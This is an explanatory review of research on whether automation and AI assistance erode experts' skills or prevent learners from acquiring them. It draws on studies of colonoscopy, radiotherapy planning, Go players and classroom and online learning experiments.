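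People who get lost easily have more reason to buy a satnav, which could explain the first result. But Dahmani and Bohbot found that the heavy users did not think they had a worse sense of direction to begin with. The follow-up makes it more likely that the satnav contributed, though it included only 13 people. A later meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), found that people who use GPS more tend to know their surroundings less well and have a poorer sense of direction. Most of the studies it covers measured GPS use and these abilities at the same time, so it can't show which causes which.

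There is better evidence that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk unfamiliar routes. Afterwards, those who had followed a GPS device drew less accurate maps than those who had first walked the route with a guide.

### Calculators in schools

Calculators are the most reassuring case. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. When pupils could use calculators in both lessons and tests, they became better at calculation and problem solving. When they took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but learning with calculators had not held back their mathematical skills.

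An earlier meta-analysis of 79 studies, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), found one important exception. Fourth-grade pupils of average ability, aged about nine or ten, became worse at basic skills if they used calculators continually. An opinion piece in Work Shift similarly argues that mental arithmetic suffered when schools introduced calculators before children had learned the basics.

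Schools kept teaching arithmetic, so the good results come from calculators combined with ordinary teaching. They are weak evidence of what would happen to pupils who never had to calculate for themselves.

### The accounting firm

Most AI users resemble office workers more than pilots. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a Finnish accounting firm whose software automated the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. It calculated how much value each asset lost every year and recorded the loss. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they could no longer do the work properly themselves.

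Nobody had noticed this. As the accountants came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, let some of their own knowledge lapse and became less able to judge its results, all of which made them rely on it more. Their managers had no reason to worry, because the accounts kept coming out right. Since the accountants normally worked with the software, nobody could see what they could do alone until it was gone.

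The study covers a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed the decline afterwards, mainly from interviews. They couldn't measure how good the accountants had been before. But the case shows how a whole organisation can lose a skill without anyone deciding to give it up, which a simulator can't show.

### What carries over to AI

Some of this should apply to AI without much change. A lawyer who stops drafting contracts loses practice whether a chatbot or a junior colleague writes the drafts. Recent practice will probably matter more than years of experience. If the research on pilots is a guide, people will keep routine skills, such as writing a smooth sentence, longer than the ability to spot what is missing from an argument. They may not notice the loss while they still have the AI's help.

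Complacency could be a bigger problem with AI assistants than it was with earlier machines. An autopilot that disconnects sets off an alarm, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. As AI improves, errors will become rarer and people will have less reason to look for them. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post on Bainbridge's paper, applies the paper's argument to office workers who supervise AI agents and are expected to step in when something goes wrong. Those workers usually have no equivalent of airline pilots' regular simulator checks, or of the permission many airlines give pilots to switch off the automation for practice.

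Other findings may not carry over, because each earlier tool replaced a narrow skill. Someone whose satnav fails can still read a sign or ask for directions. Work Shift argues that AI is different because it affects reasoning, writing, analysis, programming and decision-making at once. If someone uses the same assistant to research a question, write the answer and check it, they lose practice in the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

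It is reasonable to worry that AI will weaken people's reasoning in general, but none of the evidence from earlier automation shows this happening. The pilots who had trouble navigating were not shown to reason worse about anything else, and pupils with calculators did not become worse at solving problems. The most direct evidence of deskilling by AI comes from a system that does one narrow job, helping doctors find growths during colonoscopies. People also reason all day about things they never ask an AI about, and most workers still use AI for only a small part of their time.

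A general-purpose assistant can also help people practise in ways that earlier machines, such as autopilots and calculators, couldn't. If the user wants, it can explain an answer or ask a pupil to try the sum first. Whether AI weakens people's skills will therefore depend more on how they use it than it did with autopilots, and the people who most need the practice may be the least inclined to ask for it.

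## Whether experienced workers lose skill when AI assists them

Colonoscopy has given researchers their best chance so far to measure how AI affects an expert's skill. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In some clinics, an AI analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

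### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using such an AI at the end of 2021. The clinics were part of a larger trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on its off days in the three months afterwards. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI's arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

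Before their clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

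| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38% | 45% |

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the result. At these clinics, the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. This was mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have had less time for each patient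 or been more tired.

The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result hardly changed, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the procedure. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could greatly affect how much they found. The biggest fall, about 12 points, was at the clinic that had started with the highest rate. If that clinic had had an unusually good autumn, its rate would probably have dropped anyway.

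Detection was also lower than expected with the AI on. An earlier trial had found that this AI raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had kept their skill and the patients had been similar, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of procedures with its help, but they found them in 25.3%. So the cause probably affected procedures both with and without the AI. A loss of skill could do that, since the doctor still has to point the camera at the growth, but so could a busier clinic or healthier patients.

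The number of adenomas found per procedure fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, but the decline narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes this lack of significance, which critics find hard to reconcile with a loss of skill, but the similar size of the two declines weakens their objection. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, is more reassuring, though these were too rare for the study to detect a small change.

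Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget anything, and they kept practising without AI on days when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping to detect growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a growth may keep waiting when the AI is off. This would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and probably easier to reverse, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient.

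In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favorable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths might spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. That may happen, but the study shows no sign of a benefit, since the doctors found no more advanced adenomas than before. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

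### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

A longer study from Japan, however, found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to the same number without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed them. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the centre introduced AI got better at finding them without its help. The others neither improved nor declined.

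*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring, but points out that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also improve over three years whatever tools they use, so steady or rising results could hide a loss relative to how well they would have done without the AI. Only a comparison with similar doctors who had never used the AI could reveal such a loss.

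In February 2026 the journal published an exchange of letters about the study. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) observed that the doctors had found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. They suggested that the boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so finding them would hardly have depended on AI. Okumura thought the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching had missed. But such differences would also weaken the study's reassuring result, because they could have raised the detection rate in the rooms without AI.

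Henry and East also cited a gap in high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. The gap nearly disappears in the raw counts, as doctors found 79 without AI and 72 with it. The percentages in Okumura's reply, 4.6% and 3.0%, appear to be shares of all growths found, and that share falls when AI helps doctors find more small growths.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them ended with a higher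 rate than they started with, and three with a lower one. With so few doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't helped these six doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors kept using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped by the last measurement. This could explain why those two studies disagree, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection didn't fall.

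By far the largest recent study did not measure how well doctors perform without AI, so it can't show whether they lost skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes how the US Veterans Health Administration gave AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers had no record of which procedures used AI, but about three quarters of the doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up procedures. Doctors could have become worse at working without AI even while their facilities' results improved.

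The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, leaves the question open. He compares the AI to reversing cameras, which may prevent accidents but also make drivers more accident-prone without them. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar worry from an accompanying editorial, that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. AI could also hide an expert's loss of skill, as the software at the Finnish accounting firm did.

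### Cancer specialists

Statistics on results can miss changes in how people work. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes during the first year that a North American hospital system with five sites used an AI to plan radiation treatment. A good plan gives the tumour a high dose and spares the healthy organs around it. The researchers worked with 42 doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. They held interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people think aloud as they worked.

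By the hospital's own measures, the AI made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often sensed immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. Experienced staff were more careful with unusual cases, and one senior doctor ignored the AI's plans for those.

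The researchers directly observed workers exploring fewer alternatives, so that evidence is fairly strong. The evidence that the workers lost skill is mostly self-reported. The only test was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. Partway through the year, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why, so the study doesn't show the effect of the AI alone.

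One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with the caseload without the AI. She thought she had become slower, but the hospital was also treating more patients because planning took less time. An employer can therefore make its staff dependent on AI without any of them losing skill, by giving them as much work as they can do with its help.

### Radiologists and programmers

Radiologists also seem to challenge AI less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at a large hospital system over 12 years. In the first year with AI, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but disagreement then fell sharply. They may have learned when the AI was right or started checking it less carefully. Estimates of the AI's effects are still in progress, and agreement rates don't measure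 how well radiologists would read scans alone.

An experiment on breast screening separates the two questions better. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), apparently covering the same study, reported that experienced radiologists dealt well with the AI's false alarms but tended to go along with it when it missed a cancer. The experiment was a short test of complacency, so it can't show how years of such help would affect the readers' skill.

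There is even less evidence about senior programmers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry data on code and programmers' own reports. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. They describe a growing amount of work directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. Engineers who do more of this presumably write less code, but the surveys asked for perceptions and did not test skill.

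A trial with 52 software engineers tested how much they learned from an unfamiliar task. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents it as evidence of deskilling, but it provides little evidence about whether people forget what they already know.

### What professionals believe about their own skill

Scientific American reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show how many of them have lost any skill. Some may have noticed a real change in themselves, and others may only have read about the Polish study.

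The best-known survey of office workers has the same limits. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who used generative AI at work for examples of how they had used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The researchers didn't test anyone's thinking. Checking the AI's work less can also be sensible if the AI is good at the task.

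People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Of the veterans' doctors who answered the survey, 40% thought the AI had made no difference to their detection rate, although detection at their facilities had gone up. If people can misjudge their speed on a job they have just finished, they can also misjudge a slow change in their skill, in either direction.

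### Go players

Professional Go players are the best example of experts whose unaided skill improved after AI arrived. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within a few years players could study with programs no human could beat. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after the superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were more likely to be good than new moves had been in the past.

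This is another before-and-after comparison, with no group of professionals who went without the programs. But decades of nearly level results make a coincidence much less likely than in a six-month study. A more serious problem is that a program judged the moves, so players who had memorised a program's favourite openings would get higher marks whether or not they understood them.

The main difference between Go professionals and the doctors in the Polish clinics is when they get help. Go professionals study with a program, but the rules forbid them to use one during a game. They practice choosing moves as much as before, and afterwards they can find out which choices were mistakes. Their income also depends on how well they play alone. In a colonoscopy, the AI may mark a growth before the doctor has a chance to find it, and the clinic counts the growth whether the doctor or the AI saw it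 first.

The Go players show that experts can learn a great deal from AI when they still do the whole task themselves, so they aren't evidence against the Polish result. Some doctors may also learn from help during the task, which would explain why the stronger Japanese doctors improved. They could have learned from the boxes what they had been overlooking.

### A trial that could settle the question

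The evidence that AI makes experienced people worse at working alone is still weak. One study found a decline, two others found none, and all three concerned the same narrow task. None of the studies of established professionals described here measured how well they worked alone after long use of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. The evidence that experts check AI's work less carefully than they should is somewhat stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly concluded that studies suggest reliance on AI can harm doctors' performance but don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

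Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which every doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This would control for differences between doctors, and an event such as the suspension of screening would affect both conditions about equally. But if using AI had a lasting effect on doctors' skill, whether good or bad, those who used it first would carry that effect into their period without it.

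A more reliable design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for at least a year. Everyone would take the same unaided tests before, during and some months after that period. The tests would include recorded procedures in which the locations of the growths were already known, so differences between patients could not affect the scores. The researchers would also compare real procedures done without AI and record how long each inspection took. They would need about 820 of these procedures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, and probably many more, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

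The Veterans Health Administration nearly ran this trial. It assigned the AI to facilities at random, with hundreds of doctors in each group, and the main thing missing was a test of how they performed with the AI switched off. After seeing the results, it decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will make it much harder to find a comparison group of doctors who have never used them.

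## Whether people who learn with AI acquire the skill

Researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing beginners who learned with AI to similar beginners who didn't. This comparison is easier to arrange for learners than for doctors. Researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Some of these experiments found that practising with AI left people less able to work alone, while others found the opposite.

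### Maths pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which took place at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a guided tutor, an AI set up to give hints and withhold full answers. Both AI tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.

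During practice, pupils who used the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those who had only textbooks, and pupils who used the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the guided tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

The percentages look large partly because the problems were hard. The textbook group averaged only 32 points out of 100 in the exam, so the open chatbot group's loss was about 5 points, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. The guided tutor group did better in practice, but the tutor neither harmed nor improved their exam scores by a detectable amount. Its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

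An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the open chatbot did harm. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But there was little sign that its mistakes had misled them, since their exam scores did not fall clearly more on the kinds of problem it usually got wrong. More likely, pupils who copied answers did worse because they missed the practice. They wrongly thought they had learned as much as anyone else. Pupils with the guided tutor also wrongly believed that it had improved their exam results.

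The guided tutor gave hints instead of answers, but unlike the open chatbot, it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from withholding answers. It also took place at only one school, and students took the exam straight after practising.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults online for three shorter experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second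 experiment also used fractions, and the third used practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
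| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the comparison group lost its weakest members.

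The second experiment is much better. Everyone first tried three easy fractions alone, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to leave out, so they excluded similar shares of both groups. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared before the test just as the AI did. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still more than chance would easily produce. But in both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, and people who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier may simply have remembered it.

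Liu and colleagues also concluded that AI makes people give up sooner. People who had used AI skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, while in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The reading result suggests that the effect is not limited to arithmetic, but it comes from the smallest of the three experiments, in which the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

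Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. In each experiment, extra skips make up about half of the gap in problems solved. Part of the apparent difference in ability is therefore a lower willingness to try, among people who earned the same either way and had just lost a convenient helper. People facing a real exam might try harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. If that change lasts, it could do more harm than one missed practice session, because people who give up early also practise less.

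After the second experiment, people who'd had access to AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. This doesn't establish that asking for answers does the harm or that asking for hints is safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, though neither group had used AI. People who choose not to use AI when they have it are presumably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who ask for hints. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy fractions, but such a short test could easily miss a difference in skill, and it hardly measures determination.

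### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the trial with 52 software engineers that Scientific American reported. The engineers, most of them junior, had 35 minutes to write two pieces of software with a code library they didn't know. One group had an AI assistant that could write all of the code on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

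The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though it is often reported as a score 17% lower. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which may have been chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

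The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was good practice for the quiz. Supervising an AI that writes code requires the same practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How the engineers used AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
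|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
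| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

If these differences are real, an engineer can let AI write the code and still learn, provided they study it afterwards. But the evidence for this comes from two people. As with the fractions, engineers who bother to ask questions may learn more whatever tools they have.

### Puzzles and brain recordings

One way around the problem of choice is to vary how much people must give up to get help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 adults use clues to put six objects in order. A solved puzzle earned one point. For 20 minutes, one group could give up a tenth of a point to have a simulated AI reveal an object's position, a second group could do so for nearly twice that, and a third had no help.

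All three groups got better at the puzzles and were equally accurate afterwards without help. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group that never had help. It also improved less in correct placements per minute, but that difference passes only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues emphasise that people who spent more of their time reasoning before asking for help improved more. People chose how much to reason first, so this result has the same weakness as the split between hints and answers. How often they asked for help made no difference to how much they improved.

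The study that drew the most public attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is among the weakest. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third of the people used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Only 18 came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between parts of the brain, remembered their essays worst and felt least that the essays were their own. Some of these differences persisted when they wrote without tools.

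Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better in the fourth session. Weaker connections need not mean less thinking, they add, because a shift of attention or lower motivation could produce the same pattern. Other scientists gave similar warnings in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

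The memory result is believable but is weak evidence about skill. People will struggle to quote an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote, whether or not they have become worse at writing one themselves.

### Learners who gained from AI

An ordinary chatbot does not always hinder learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI they liked, and about two thirds of them did. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the group allowed AI scored nearly 7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later it was still 5 points ahead, and the essays its members then wrote alone were clearer and more relevant to the question.

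The students with AI broke the rules more often during the first test, and the researchers estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on that test. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. Still, the experiment is larger than Shen and Tamkin's and, unlike theirs, includes a second test after a delay.

The students with AI may have gained because they spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching, and the test covered the subject rather than drafting. Students who mostly had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but that advantage vanished when they had to write alone.

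Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised alone, although they had made less effort, spending less time and typing less. Contractor and Reyes put the advantage at 0.41 standard deviations in a test a day later. People who only read an AI-written example did about as well as those who used the tool, so people seem to have learned from seeing the example. A reader can learn the formula for a cover letter from one good example, but this is less true of a legal argument.

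Carefully designed tutoring has produced some of the best results. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard students, who each took one lesson in class and the other at home with an AI tutor. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students solve problems together and discuss them. Students scored higher after the AI lesson, as *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) also recounts. But the researchers had built the tutor for those lessons and tested students immediately afterwards. The tutor also let students go at their own pace, which may account for some of its advantage.

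Simpler help, such as written hints, can also work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Maths hints written by ChatGPT raised scores by 17%, while scores rose by less than 2% for people who got no hints. Hints written by human tutors produced gains that did not differ significantly from those of ChatGPT's hints.

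AI can also give learners feedback on their attempts instead of doing the task for them. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy to someone in difficulty, while an AI assessed what they wrote and suggested improvements. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures, far more than in most of the other experiments.

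The best workplace evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-service agents whose company was introducing an AI that suggested replies during live chats. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. They seem to have learned better agents' habits from its suggestions.

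This evidence comes from one company, which did not set out to test what its agents had learned. Breakdowns are also short, so they show what agents could do soon after losing the AI, not what they would remember months later. But the agents were doing real jobs, unlike the online volunteers in the experiments.

### What the averages hide

Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of mathematics teaching and estimated a gain of 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. Fan notes that they also found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than others, so the true average is probably lower. Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 of the studies and found that only 21%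 had enough participants to detect the effects they were looking for.

These averages make it unlikely that AI harms learning in general, but they are a poor guide to any particular use of it because they mix tutors that withhold answers with chatbots that supply them. A school buying an AI tool would want to know which kind it is, because Bastani and colleagues' open chatbot and guided tutor had clearly different effects even though they ran on the same model.

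### What separates the gains from the losses

Learners tend to do worse when AI does the step they are later tested on. The Turkish pupils had to solve problems in the exam, but the chatbot had solved them during practice. The software engineers had to find errors, but most had encountered fewer of them while learning because the AI wrote the code. In the experiments where learners gained, AI usually explained something, assessed the learner's own attempt, or did a different part of the job.

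Lira and colleagues' cover letter study doesn't fit this pattern, because the AI did the same task that people later had to do themselves. This may be because a finished letter shows how to write one, while the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show the working. Code also shows its working, but people have to read it to learn from it.

AI also has more to offer where the alternative teaches people less. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, learners without AI saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, so AI replaced good practice. People who practise cover letters alone get no feedback, and a new customer-service agent may get little. The physics lessons are a partial exception because the AI tutor beat good teaching, but it was also much better designed than a general chatbot.

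The third difference is time. Contractor and Reyes's students had 35 minutes and little else to do, so they used the time they saved on drafting to read. Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner. Students who spend the saved time on leisure don't get the extra learning.

No experiment has varied all of these factors separately, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. Among the studies that found losses, only Bastani and colleagues' directly tested the tool's design. Their guided tutor prevented the loss but didn't produce a gain. Withholding answers is not enough by itself. In a semester-long trial of AI feedback, beginners who got only questions to reflect on often failed to act on them.

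### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of practice. One missed practice session may not matter much, because a pupil who copies the answers one day can still learn the method later. The result is never-skilling only if most sessions go that way. The effect would also shrink if learners got better at using AI or teachers changed what they ask of students.

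Immediate tests can also understate the harm if AI removes the struggle from learning. Fan points to a well-established finding in research on learning that practice that feels harder often leads to better results later. Someone who struggles through a problem alone may do no better on a test that afternoon but remember more a month later.

The few delayed tests disagree as much as the immediate ones. Lira and colleagues found a gain after one day, and Contractor and Reyes found one after a week. Barcaui (2025) found a loss after 45 days, the longest delay among these experiments. In that trial, 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 points lower on a later surprise test. All three studies tested how long learning from one episode lasts. None followed people who kept using AI throughout, so they don't show the cumulative effect of years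 of use.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is mild evidence that harm doesn't build up quickly. But the studies it pools were not designed to follow anyone for years, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

Records from learning platforms cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of answers on a commercial maths platform, including almost three years of answers given after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students began to spend less time on problems that AI can easily answer, and their scores on such problems later fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Widespread copying from AI would produce this pattern. The researchers could not see who used AI,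 so something else that changed in those years could be the cause, though it would have to affect mainly the problems AI can answer and mainly the supervised tests.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer users of a competitive programming platform practise in a way that looks like working with AI, but it could not establish that AI was the cause.

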